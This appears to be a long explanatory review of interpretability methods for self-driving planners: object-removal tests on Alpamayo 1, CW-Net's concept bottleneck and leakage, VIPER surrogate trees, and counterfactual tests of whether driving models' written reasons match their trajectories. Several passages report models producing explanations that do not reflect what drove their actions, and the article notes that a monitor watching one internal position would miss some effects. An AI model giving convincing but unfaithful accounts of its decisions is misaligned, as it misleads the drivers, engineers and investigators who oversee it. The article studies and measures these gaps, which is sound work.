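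These rankings are noisy, so not all of the movement in them can be blamed on the model. When Panda and colleagues ran the whole test three times with different random seeds, only 5.7 per cent of objects kept the same AD rank, and 39.7 per cent of those in the top three stayed there. An object's rank varied by 4.7 places on average; in a scene with 15 objects, purely random ranks would vary by about 7.5. The rankings therefore contain some information, but too little to establish which object mattered in a particular scene. Panda and colleagues similarly trust the patterns for whole classes but not the results for single objects.

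They suggest that the model combines several cues that all support stopping, such as a person on a crosswalk and two red lights. Removing any one of them would then change little, as with the pedestrian and the red light in the PilotNet section. But redundant cues alone can't explain why the ranks changed between runs, because the images were the same each time. That variation must come from the random sampling of trajectories, which matters more when the real effects are small.

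Another result fits the noise explanation. In 49.3 per cent of cases, removing an object brought the model's best trajectory closer to the path the human driver took. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not simply track the most safety-critical object, but shifts in random directions could also produce a figure near one half.

The generator's repainting may also affect the decision. The most influential object in each scene covered 38,706 pixels on average and the second most influential covered 13,932, so the edits with the largest effects also repainted the most image. Removing a bus may change the decision because the bus is gone or because a large area is now invented street. Repainting a similar patch of empty road would help separate these explanations, but the study reports no such control.

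### Following a removal through the layers

Panda and colleagues also looked for the point inside Alpamayo 1 at which each removal made a difference. The model has three parts: a vision encoder with 27 blocks, a language model with 36 layers and a "trajectory expert" that produces the path. At each stage they compared the internal values for the original and edited images using

δ = 1 − cos(h_original, h_edited)

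Here h is the list of internal values at one position. A δ of 0 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a larger δ means they differ more.

In the vision encoder, δ at the removed object's position was negative and about a ten-millionth in size. Panda and colleagues interpret this to mean that the repainted patch was more consistent than the original. But one minus a cosine cannot be negative, and a ten-millionth is about the size of rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic. The measurement probably missed the change, since the later parts of the model receive the image only through this encoder.

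In the language model, there was almost no difference between the original and edited scenes for the first 15 layers or so. The difference at the object's position then grew for buses and trucks, reaching about 0.06 and 0.02 in the last layer, but stayed near zero for cars and bicycles. Removing a bus changed the values for the image as a whole even more than those where the bus had been, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the surrounding scene. At the last position in the sequence, which summarises the scene for the trajectory expert, the difference peaked around layers 20 to 25 and then shrank, with a median of only 0.0002 at the handover.

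The researchers then sorted the removals by whether the change at the handover and the change in the model's accuracy were each above or below the median.

| Name in the study | Change at the handover | Change in accuracy | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | Large | Large | 33.0% |
| Transparent | Small | Small | 33.1% |
| Decoupled | Large | Small | 16.9% |
| Silent | Small | Large | 16.9% |

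If the two changes were unrelated, each group would contain about a quarter of the removals. The handover therefore helps predict the effect on the output, but the prediction is wrong about a third of the time. The silent cases matter most for safety checks, because a monitor that watched only the handover would miss them. Panda and colleagues conclude that the influence bypasses the handover position and that the trajectory expert strongly amplifies tiny differences, by more than 1,000 times in three scenes. Those ratios come from dividing by numbers close to zero, so they are weak evidence of amplification.

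The researchers also tried a logit lens, which translates internal values into the words the model would be most likely to write if it had to write at that point. Removing a bus sometimes made the word "bus" slightly more likely. They conclude that the model does not represent objects as words at any layer. However, the logit lens was designed for text and may not work on image positions. The researchers also acknowledge that their methods show what changed but not why.

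### Unlikely edits and missing motion

The smallest edit may not be possible on a real road. STEEX can turn "move forward" into "stop" by fading a green light until no lamp is lit, because this is a small change to the code. This may not matter much to an engineer looking for faults, since a red gleam on a building should never stop a car, however rare such gleams are. An accident investigator may ask something more specific, such as whether the car would have braked if the pedestrian had been a metre closer. OCTET can move a chosen object, but it specifies positions in the image, not in metres of road.

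Still images also leave out motion. A car 20 metres ahead may be pulling away or stopping hard, and an edit that moves it closer does not show which. The Valeo classifiers took in only one frame. Panda and colleagues also gave Alpamayo 1 a single frame and blanked out every camera except the front one, so it may respond differently with its normal inputs. They propose editing several frames at once in future work, which would require the generator to keep the changes consistent across frames.

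Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) offer a partial solution in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. Their planner receives one front-camera image and four seconds of the car's own past motion. They edited the image while keeping the past motion and the intended route the same. In one example, turning green lights red changed the planned trajectory from continuing forward to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. Because the past motion was unchanged, the car's own speed can't explain these differences. Gagvani and colleagues warn that imperfect edits may have influenced the results. The planner also received no record of how other road users had been moving. All the tests used recorded data, so they can't show whether the car would have stopped before the junction.

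## CW-Net: a planner that decides through named concepts

CW-Net, short for concept-wrapper network, makes the last stage of a planner work from named values, such as "close to cyclist". Editing a street scene can show that a bus or a red light mattered to a planner, but it doesn't make the values inside the planner easier to read. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional published CW-Net in Nature on 2 September 2026. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) had described an earlier version in a preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. They call its explanations causally faithful because the planner computes its choice only from the named concepts.

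The idea comes from concept bottleneck models, which researchers have used mostly to classify images. MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* gives the example of a bird classifier that could first score concepts like "yellow legs" and "blue wings" and then predict "barn swallow" from those scores. A person who notices a wrong score can correct it and get a new prediction.

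### New last layers for an old planner

Motional's original planner works from the output of the perception module, not from camera images. It chooses a trajectory in five steps:

1. It receives a description s of the scene, which includes the objects around the car, the map and the route.
2. A generator proposes k candidate trajectories, τ_1 to τ_k.
3. An encoder turns the scene into a list of numbers, h.
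4. A second encoder, E, combines h with each candidate τ_i to give another list of numbers, z_i.
5. A reward layer, R, turns z_i into a single reward r_i, and the planner picks the candidate with the highest reward.

The engineers trained this planner by inverse reinforcement learning on 80 hours of expert driving. A high reward means a trajectory resembles what a human would do in that situation.

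CW-Net removes only the reward layer. A concept classifier, C, takes its place and turns z_i into a short list of concept scores, c_i. A new reward layer, R′, then computes the reward from those scores:

original: r_i = R(z_i)
CW-Net: c_i = C(z_i), then r′_i = R′(c_i)

The generator and both encoders are frozen, so training leaves them unchanged. The two new parts learn together, with two targets:

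loss = concept loss + choice loss
choice loss = −log [ exp(r′_j) / Σ_i exp(r′_i) ]

The concept loss falls as the scores get closer to the labels, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", on the training scenes. In the choice loss, j is the trajectory that the original planner picked, so the loss falls as CW-Net raises that trajectory's reward relative to the others. Because the target is the original planner's choice rather than the human driver's, CW-Net also learns to repeat the planner's mistakes, which is useful if the aim is to explain them.

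### One score that changes the decision

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are two candidates, "drive on" and "stop", and two concepts, "approaching stopped vehicle" and "fast". The reward layer adds twice the first concept's score to the second's.

| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle | Fast | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 × 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.3 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.5 |

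The car stops. If an engineer lowers the stopped-vehicle score for "stop" from 0.7 to 0.4, the reward for "stop" drops to 0.9 and the car drives on. An engineer can't run this experiment on an ordinary planner, because nobody knows which of its values to change.

The example also shows a complication. If the engineer lowers the stopped-vehicle score by 0.2 for both candidates, the rewards become 0.9 and 1.1, and the car still stops. With a reward layer like this one, only the differences between candidates matter:

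r′_stop − r′_drive = Σ_m w_m · (c_stop,m − c_drive,m)

Here w_m is the weight of concept m. The display in Motional's test car showed only the chosen trajectory's scores, so a high score doesn't establish that the concept determined the car's choice. In the example, the display would read 70 per cent for "approaching stopped vehicle", and a driver would naturally take that as the reason for stopping. But if "drive on" had also scored 0.7 on that concept, its reward would have been 2.3 and the car would not have stopped.

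### Parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net on a real car, on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, accompanied by a support engineer and a researcher. The dashboard showed a map with the detected objects, the planned trajectory and the concept scores as percentages.

In the first test, the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver manually moved the car away from them and switched self-driving back on. The score fell and the car drove off. This fits the display's explanation, but moving the car also gave the planner a new starting position, and in simulation the same planner was weakest at pulling away from a standstill. Removing the parked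 cars and leaving the test car in place would have been a cleaner test.

According to a footnote in the preprint, this test used a different design, in which the classifier read the same values as the original reward layer, but the original layer still determined the choice. The scores on the display had no influence on the car, so the test provides no evidence of causal faithfulness, even if it shows that the display is useful.

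In the second test, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with nearly the same scores. After aligning the two recordings in time, the researchers measured a distance of 1.12 between the concept curves and 1.6 between the speed curves, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events.

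The second run rules out the cone as the cause, but it is weaker evidence for the stopped-vehicle concept, because anything else that stayed in place would have produced the same result. The score might even be a consequence of the plan to stop. The classifier's inputs combine the scene with a candidate trajectory, and human drivers in training scenes with a stopped vehicle ahead presumably slowed down. The classifier may therefore have learned to give a high score to any trajectory that brakes, much as the dashboard light in de Haan and colleagues' example came on because the driver was braking. An engineer could check this by holding the score down and seeing whether the planner still planned a stop. Kenny and colleagues changed what was on the road but report no test in which they changed the scores.

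In the third test, the driver approached a cyclist who was crossing, swaying or standing still, and switched on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped every time, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver gradually noticed the low score and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers analysed the runs afterwards and found that perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists. It had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and the car's rule-based safety systems had overruled it. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* calls the system that stopped the car an emergency braking procedure.

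The driver was right to be more careful. But the cyclist test also shows the limit of CW-Net's explanations, because the concepts explained a plan that the car did not carry out. Tomov (2026) writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the research, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it", but the cyclist test, described in the same article, is a counterexample.

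The researchers connected CW-Net to the car through Lab2Car, software for testing experimental planners, so the car never followed CW-Net's plans directly. Lab2Car treats the planner's trajectory as a rough sketch, works out limits from the road edges and other road users, and then computes a smooth trajectory that stays within them (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024, *Lab2Car*). This can change the driving a great deal. In simulations with a different learned planner, taking account of other road users reduced the average number of front collisions per scenario from 0.063 to 0.008 and the average distance covered from 214 to 136 metres.

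Heim and colleagues note that the wrapper can hide unsafe planning, and they suggest comparing the sketch with the final trajectory to detect it. Similarly, comparing the planner's trajectory with what the car did would have exposed the cyclist fault without any named concepts. But that comparison would not have shown the driver what kind of object the planner was missing, and it would probably be harder to read from the driver's seat.

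### Equal driving, poor concept detection

Kenny and colleagues compared how CW-Net and the original planner drove in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded drives. A score of 1 is best.

| Type of scenario | Number | Avoiding at-fault collisions: CW-Net | Original | Progress along the route: CW-Net | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 968 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.940 | 0.939 |
| Slowing from high speed | 1,099 | 0.945 | 0.943 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
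| Starting from a standstill | 919 | 0.807 | 0.803 | 0.741 | 0.736 |

All but two of the differences between CW-Net and the original planner are below 1 per cent. The exceptions, of 1.1 and 1.3 per cent, are in distance errors after starting from a standstill, and both favour CW-Net. They appear in the preprint's full results, although the preprint and Tomov's 2026 account both state that every difference is below 1 per cent. A close match is expected because CW-Net learned to copy the original and picked the same trajectory in 94 to 95 per cent of test cases.

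The concept classifier did much worse. On held-out data in the preprint, its mean accuracy was 54 per cent. Its precision, the share of detections that were correct, was 23 per cent, and its recall, the share of labelled cases that it found, was 77 per cent. These averages cover two sets of concepts, and the results differed widely between them.

| Concept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 73% | 93% |
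| Pickup or drop-off zone | 30% | 86% |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 20% | 89% |
| Traffic light | 16% | 62% |
| Close to another vehicle | 10% | 81% |
| Pedestrian | 3% | 84% |
| Stop sign | 3% | 84% |
| Close to cyclist | 0% | 42% |

The classifier detected most instances of the labeled concepts but also reported many that were not in the labels. Four out of five detections of "approaching stopped vehicle" were wrong, so false detections like the one near the cone should be common. These rates depend on the score required to count as a detection. A driver who saw percentages could ignore the low ones.

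The last row affects how to interpret the cyclist test, because a classifier that misses more than half of labelled cyclists can give a low score for many reasons. The driver could not have known that the planner lacked the inputs. Kenny and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that the training data may have included too few cyclists, or that their training method may have handled rare concepts badly. All of these faults would look the same on the dashboard. The low score was a good reason to investigate, and the investigation found the fault.

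The 2026 accounts are more positive about the classifier. MIT News reports that training on 130 million labelled examples lets it identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. But The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the published paper's supplementary results still show classification errors.

### Information that the names leave out

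Surprisingly, concept scores with so many errors are enough to reproduce 94 per cent of the planner's choices. One possible explanation is leakage, where a concept score carries information about something other than the concept it is named after. For example, the stopped-vehicle score might be 81 per cent when there is also a red light and 84 per cent when there isn't. A driver would read both as "probably a stopped vehicle", but the difference could change which trajectory the reward layer ranks highest.

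Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define one form of leakage with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the model's score, C is the true label and Y is the decision. In other words, the score predicts the decision better than a correct label would. Parisini and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that has to learn two yes-or-no concepts and answer "yes" if at least one is present. When the training put little weight on getting the concepts right, the score for the first concept looked more like the final answer than like the concept.

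They find that leakage comes from scores that can carry too much extra information, incomplete lists of concepts, weak training on the concepts, and a final layer unsuited to the task. CW-Net's list is incomplete, since a dozen or so concepts cannot cover everything that matters at a busy junction. Its scores also vary continuously. A model that rounds each concept to yes or no and trains its two parts separately cannot leak in this way, but CW-Net trains them together.

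CW-Net's scene labels also can't explain why it prefers one trajectory to another. A label such as "intersection" is equally true of every candidate trajectory, so correct labels would give every candidate the same score, and the planner can choose only because the scores differ. Other concepts, such as "slow", "left" and "straight", describe the trajectory itself, and perhaps they mostly determine the choice. In that case, the driver may notice "approaching stopped vehicle" when "slow" determined the choice. If the scene concepts determine it instead, they do so through score differences that their labels can't explain.

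Good driving doesn't show that a planner's concepts are free of leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that even accurate concepts can leak, and that the leak is hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect a model's performance. The paper trains one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's concept scores. If the second classifier predicts the answer better, the scores contain information that the labels don't. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so a model that still gets the right answers must be passing other information through the scores. One type of bottleneck leaked strongly in these tests because its last layer predicted the answer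 from continuous concept scores.

Either test would suit CW-Net. If a version trained on shuffled labels still chose the same trajectory as the original planner 94 per cent of the time, the concept names on the dashboard would mean very little. The preprint reports no such test, and outsiders can't run one on the same planner because Motional has not released the model weights.

Some leakage may be useful. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model often needs leaked information to be accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes judging a model partly by whether its answers improve when people correct its concepts, which would show that it uses them properly. He adds that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This is a reasonable defence for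 an engineer who wants a car that drives well and responds sensibly to corrections. It is much less helpful to an accident investigator, who needs to know whether the car braked because of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" or because of other information leaked into that concept's score.

Limiting an image classifier to named concepts still tends to make it less accurate. Antonio De Santis, whose team limits its own model to five concepts per prediction, told MIT News that opaque models still do better. CW-Net doesn't appear to lose accuracy this way, which makes leakage more likely, though a planner that only has to choose from a short list of trajectories may need less information than an image classifier.

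### Why the planner detected a stopped vehicle

Even if there is no leakage and the car near the cone did stop because of "approaching stopped vehicle", an engineer would still want to know why the planner detected a stopped vehicle on an empty road. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net cannot explain the detection. The cause lies in the frozen layers, which are as opaque as before.

CW-Net's predecessor, the prototype-wrapper network (PW-Net), compares the current situation with specific examples, called prototypes, and bases its decision on the similarities. An engineer could look at the matched prototype and notice, for instance, that both scenes have a kerb in the same position. CW-Net replaces these examples with types of scene. Kenny and colleagues consider this more robust, and it shows which part of the training data is influencing the car at each moment, but it no longer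 provides a specific example to compare with the current scene. They suggest combining the two approaches.

An engineer could also delete or move one object at a time in the planner's input and rerun the classifier. Because the input is a list of objects rather than an image, this wouldn't require an image generator to redraw the street. If removing a particular kerb or parked car lowered the score, that object probably contributed to it.

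### A wrapper and a decision tree

CW-Net explains its own decisions more faithfully than those of the original planner. When CW-Net drives, it uses its concept scores to decide what to do. It is a close copy of the original planner, but in 5 or 6 per cent of test cases it explains a choice that the original did not make. Even when the two agree, the original did not compute concept scores to reach its decision.

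Surrogate models copy a policy entirely from the outside. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, turns a network trained by reinforcement learning into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in an action. It works like this:

1. Let the network act and record each situation together with the action it chose.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the action from the situation.
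3. Let the tree act, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree gets into.
4. Add these records to the data, train a new tree, and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

The third step matters because a tree that makes a small mistake can end up in situations that the network would have avoided, where it would otherwise have no examples to copy. VIPER also gives more weight to situations in which a mistake is expensive:

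weight(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the return after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is its estimate if it acts as usual. The weight might be 1 on an empty road, where the worst action would lower the return by 1 point, and 100 in front of a pedestrian, where it would lower the return by 100, so training prioritizes the tree's decisions near the pedestrian.

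People can read every branch of a small tree, and software can sometimes prove things about it. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree for a toy game based on Pong and proved that it never loses. But a tree trained to copy a network learns only which actions go with which situations. It might brake for a shadow whenever the network brakes for an overhead sign, if the two always occur together. CW-Net is less exposed to this problem because it keeps the original planner's frozen layers and replaces only the last one, but most of what it shares with the original is unreadable.

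Engineers could also use the tree itself as the planner, in line with Rudin's argument for readable models. But a planner in city traffic has to handle many objects moving at different speeds, and a tree that covered them all might be too large for anyone to follow.

### One driver and 120 raters

The vehicle tests show that the display could change what a safety driver believed and did, but not how often it would do so or how much of the change it caused. In the cyclist test, the driver had already approached a cyclist several times before the slower second round, and drivers may grow more careful with practice or because a researcher is in the car. The preprint doesn't describe any driver who repeated the runs without the display.

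Kenny and colleagues therefore ran an online study with 120 people in the United States, one of whom they excluded for failing attention checks. Participants watched videos of the three situations. One group saw CW-Net's explanation, and the other read that "the car learned to drive from human expert demonstrations". Both groups then rated their agreement with the driver's original, mistaken theory from 1 to 7. The average was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 without it. This difference of 1.58 standard deviations is very large, and it was statistically significant overall and for each situation.

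These ratings measure whether people believed the display. Someone who has just read that the car stopped because it was close to another vehicle will agree less that it stopped because of a drop-off zone, whether or not the display is correct. The control group read a sentence that contained no rival reason for the stop. The researchers did not ask about the new theory because the explanation would have given away the answer, but the question about the old theory has much the same weakness.

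A fourth situation shown to participants tested this by accident. The car braked for no visible reason, and the display pointed to "approaching stopped vehicle". Later analysis showed that this concept had not caused the braking. The trajectory generator had failed, and CW-Net's concepts could not reveal the failure because CW-Net only chooses among the trajectories that the generator offers. Kenny and colleagues left the case out of their results, but they report that the explanation, though wrong, still had a statistically significant effect, moving people away from the driver's theory.

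Predicting what the car will do next is a better measure, because a persuasive but false explanation should lead to wrong predictions. The published version makes more use of this measure. The Rundown describes one online study with 9 Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed data from 99 people and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The researchers reported that concept explanations improved predictions of the car's behaviour, including during surprising events in the larger study. The public-road recordings in that study came from a car driven by a person, so participants were not watching the planner drive in real traffic.

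They also weren't behind the wheel, where there is less time to think. According to The Rundown, the project's website describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. The website also says that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, and that a display in a production car would have to avoid distracting them.

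## Driving models that write out their reasons

CW-Net can display only the dozen or so concepts that its engineers chose, whereas a vision-language-action model (VLA) that writes sentences can name anything in the scene. In an example from *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, the network approaches roadworks and writes that it is nudging right to avoid construction barriers. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* promotes Alpamayo as a model that "explains its decisions to enable transparency and safety auditing". Auditors can use the text for this purpose only if it is faithful.

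The earliest texts of this kind were captions, such as those in Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X), a small collection of recorded drives published in 2018, for which people wrote down what the driver did and why. In 2023, the British company Wayve introduced LINGO-1, which commented on a drive without controlling the car. Its 2024 successor, LINGO-2, also drove the car. Other groups used AI models to write much more driving text. NVIDIA's team found that many of these texts were too vague to imply any action, or cited things like sunny weather that did not explain the driver's action. Some named causes that the driver could not have known about, because the annotator had also seen what happened after the decision.

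### One sentence, then a trajectory

Alpamayo-R1 plans in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the camera images and the car's recent motion into tokens, the units that a language model processes.
2. The language model, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason, writes a short text that links a driving decision to its cause.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them into 64 pairs of values, an acceleration a and a curvature κ for each tenth of a second.
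4. Fixed formulas turn these pairs into a path.

The formulas for the car's speed v and heading θ are

v_(i+1) = v_i + 0.1 · a_i
θ_(i+1) = θ_i + 0.1 · κ_i · v_i + 0.005 · κ_i · a_i

For example, a car might be going around a bend with a radius of 100 metres at 10 metres per second when it starts braking at 2 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later, it will be going 9.8 metres per second and will have turned a little over half a degree.

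The action expert receives the language model's internal values for the text, but also those for the images and the car's motion. In terms of probability,

P(text, trajectory | scene) = P(text | scene) · P(trajectory | text, scene)

Because the scene appears in the last term, the expert can compute a trajectory from the images without using the text. CW-Net's reward layer can't skip the concept scores in this way, since they are its only input. Whether Alpamayo uses its text depends on what it learned in training.

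### Learning to write an observer's reasons

NVIDIA first trained the model to predict trajectories, using a collection of 80,000 hours of human driving, and then trained it on the Chain of Causation dataset, which has 700,000 video segments with written causes. A human annotator watches the two seconds before the driver acts and notes anything that might have influenced the decision. The annotator sees the next six seconds only after making these notes, then chooses the decision from a list of 15, such as "yield" or "in-lane nudge", and writes a sentence linking it to the causes already noted. AI models such as GPT-5 label most of the data in a similar way.

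This procedure produces specific text, but the annotators can only infer from the video why the human driver acted. A model trained to imitate their sentences learns to write what an observer would write about such a drive. Nothing at this stage checks whether its explanation reflects how it chose its own trajectory.

Training ends with reinforcement learning, which uses three rewards. For the first, a large reasoning model compares the text with the annotators' version and grades it from 0 to 5. The second comes from a simple program that gives 1 if the text and trajectory match and 0 if they don't, for example if the text mentions slowing but the car speeds up. The third is higher for trajectories that are smooth, free of collisions and close to the human driver's. The usual measure of closeness is average displacement error (ADE), which, like Panda and colleagues' AD, is the average distance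 between two trajectories at matching moments.

NVIDIA tried the rewards on a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters, the adjustable values in a network.

| Rewards used | ADE (m) | Reasoning grade | Match between text and trajectory | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning grade | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning grade and match | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
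| Reasoning grade, match and safety | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the grade, the text became much more convincing but matched the car's planned trajectory less often than before. Adding the reward for matching fixed this, but a match doesn't show that the text influenced the trajectory. If the images alone lead the model both to write "slow down" and to plan a slower trajectory, the program still gives the output a 1.

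### Better driving, and the newer models

Learning to write out causes seemed to help Alpamayo-R1 drive. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of its six proposed trajectories had an average displacement error of 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 for a version trained without text. It left the drivable area in 11 per cent of 75 simulated scenarios, compared with 17 per cent for the other version. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. Writing the text took 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needed for each plan.

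A model may not need to write out its reasons to drive well. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters that scored higher in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's own simulator, than Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo-1.5, which have 10 billion parameters each.

Alpamayo 1 is NVIDIA's newer name for Alpamayo-R1, the model Panda and colleagues used in their tests that removed buses and traffic lights. Alpamayo-1.5 followed in March 2026. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* lists changes including a new language model, reinforcement learning and the ability to follow navigation instructions and answer questions.

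By November 2026 there were two newer models. Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters and, according to NVIDIA, takes input from up to seven cameras. Its licence allows commercial use. Alpamayo 2 Edge has 2 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a car's own computer, where it takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn an image into a trajectory. On 3 December NVIDIA (2026) added a version for humanoids and other robots.

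According to NVIDIA, Alpamayo 2 Edge saves computing time by writing out its reasoning only when needed. This could leave an investigator with no text for a phantom brake, because there seems to be nothing on the road to reason about. NVIDIA also trains the model with AlpaJudge, a separate model that scores reasoning quality and is calibrated to human ratings. The 2025 results suggest that such a reward also needs a check that the reasoning matches the car's actions.

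### Changing the text and keeping the scene

Suppose a model writes that a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk and that the car will therefore slow down. This text explains the slowing only if the trajectory depends on it, so that changing the decision in the text would change the trajectory. The text must also depend on the images, so that removing the pedestrian from them would remove her from the text.

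In October 2026, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, published *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, which tested both requirements on Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5 and two models from other groups, AutoVLA and ORION. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and its trajectory as one continuous sequence. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, then passes a list of numbers to its planner instead of the text. The researchers left out OmniDrive because its planner doesn't use its written reasoning.

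The researchers let each model write its text, made five kinds of edits to it, and had the model plan again with the same images.

| Edit | Change to the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Remove it | Nothing is left |
| Filler | Replace it with meaningless tokens of the same length | Rows of full stops |
| Swap | Insert the decision from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating to keep up with the car ahead |
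| Mistake | Have a language model write a different decision | "Nudge left" becomes "nudge right" |
| Negate | Reverse the decision with a fixed template | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes continuing at the same speed |

The researchers measured each effect as the ADE between the new trajectory and the model's original one. A high value therefore means that the edit changed the plan, whether for better or worse. Since any new wording might shift the trajectory slightly, they also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

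effect = ADE(edited, original) − ADE(paraphrased, original)

For comparison, they blanked out the cameras and measured how far that moved the trajectory. They tested AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from the public DriveLM dataset, and AutoVLA and the Alpamayo models on 349 scenes from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. The table gives the average effects in metres.

| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
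|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

The presence of text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than its meaning did. On DriveLM, deleting AutoVLA's text moved its trajectory 45 centimetres more than paraphrasing the text did, but substituting a decision from a different scene moved the trajectory only about 1 centimetre more than paraphrasing. Averaged across the two models, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had 15.65 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, compared with 3.26 per cent for edits that changed the meaning.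 Missing text may have a larger effect simply because the models were trained with text present.

The results for Alpamayo-1.5 are nearly the reverse. All three changes to the text's meaning moved its trajectory by about half a metre or more, so its text does influence its driving. But deleting the text changed the trajectory little, barely more than a paraphrase did. This suggests that the model's own text usually adds little to what the action expert already gets from the images and the car's motion.

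Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly only to the Mistake edit. Reinforcement learning may explain why Alpamayo-1.5 was more sensitive to meaning, but NVIDIA also changed the language model between the two versions, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. Manalu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the only difference between the models.

Manalu and colleagues emphasise that even the largest meaning effect is only 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison may make the text seem less influential than it is. If a model fully follows a change from "nudge left" to "nudge right", its path should move by a metre or so at most. A change from "stop" to "continue" should move it much further. If the car would otherwise have braked from 10 metres per second at 2 metres per second squared, the two paths would be about 12 metres apart on average over six seconds.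 The published averages mix both kinds of change, so 0.639 metres could mean that the model followed most of the nudges or that it largely ignored the stops. It would be more informative to divide each effect by the change in path that fully following the new text would produce.

### Removing the stated cause

To test whether the text reflects the scene, the researchers erased the object given as the cause in the text, using image editing similar to that described in the section on edited street scenes. Unlike Panda and colleagues, they edited several frames and every camera view in which the object appeared. Five people rated samples from three editing programs, and the best program averaged 4.61 out of 5 for realism and clean removal. The final set covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

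The models' new texts no longer cited the missing objects, so the text depends on the images. The trajectories did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed roughly the same. The study doesn't report the number of such cases, so we don't know how common the mismatch is.

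### Left or right in 71 of 155 scenes

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited texts matched their trajectories. For each scene in which the text gave the car's direction as left or right, they recorded the side on which the trajectory ended.

| Model and scenes | Trajectory ended on the stated side | Typical gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
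| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

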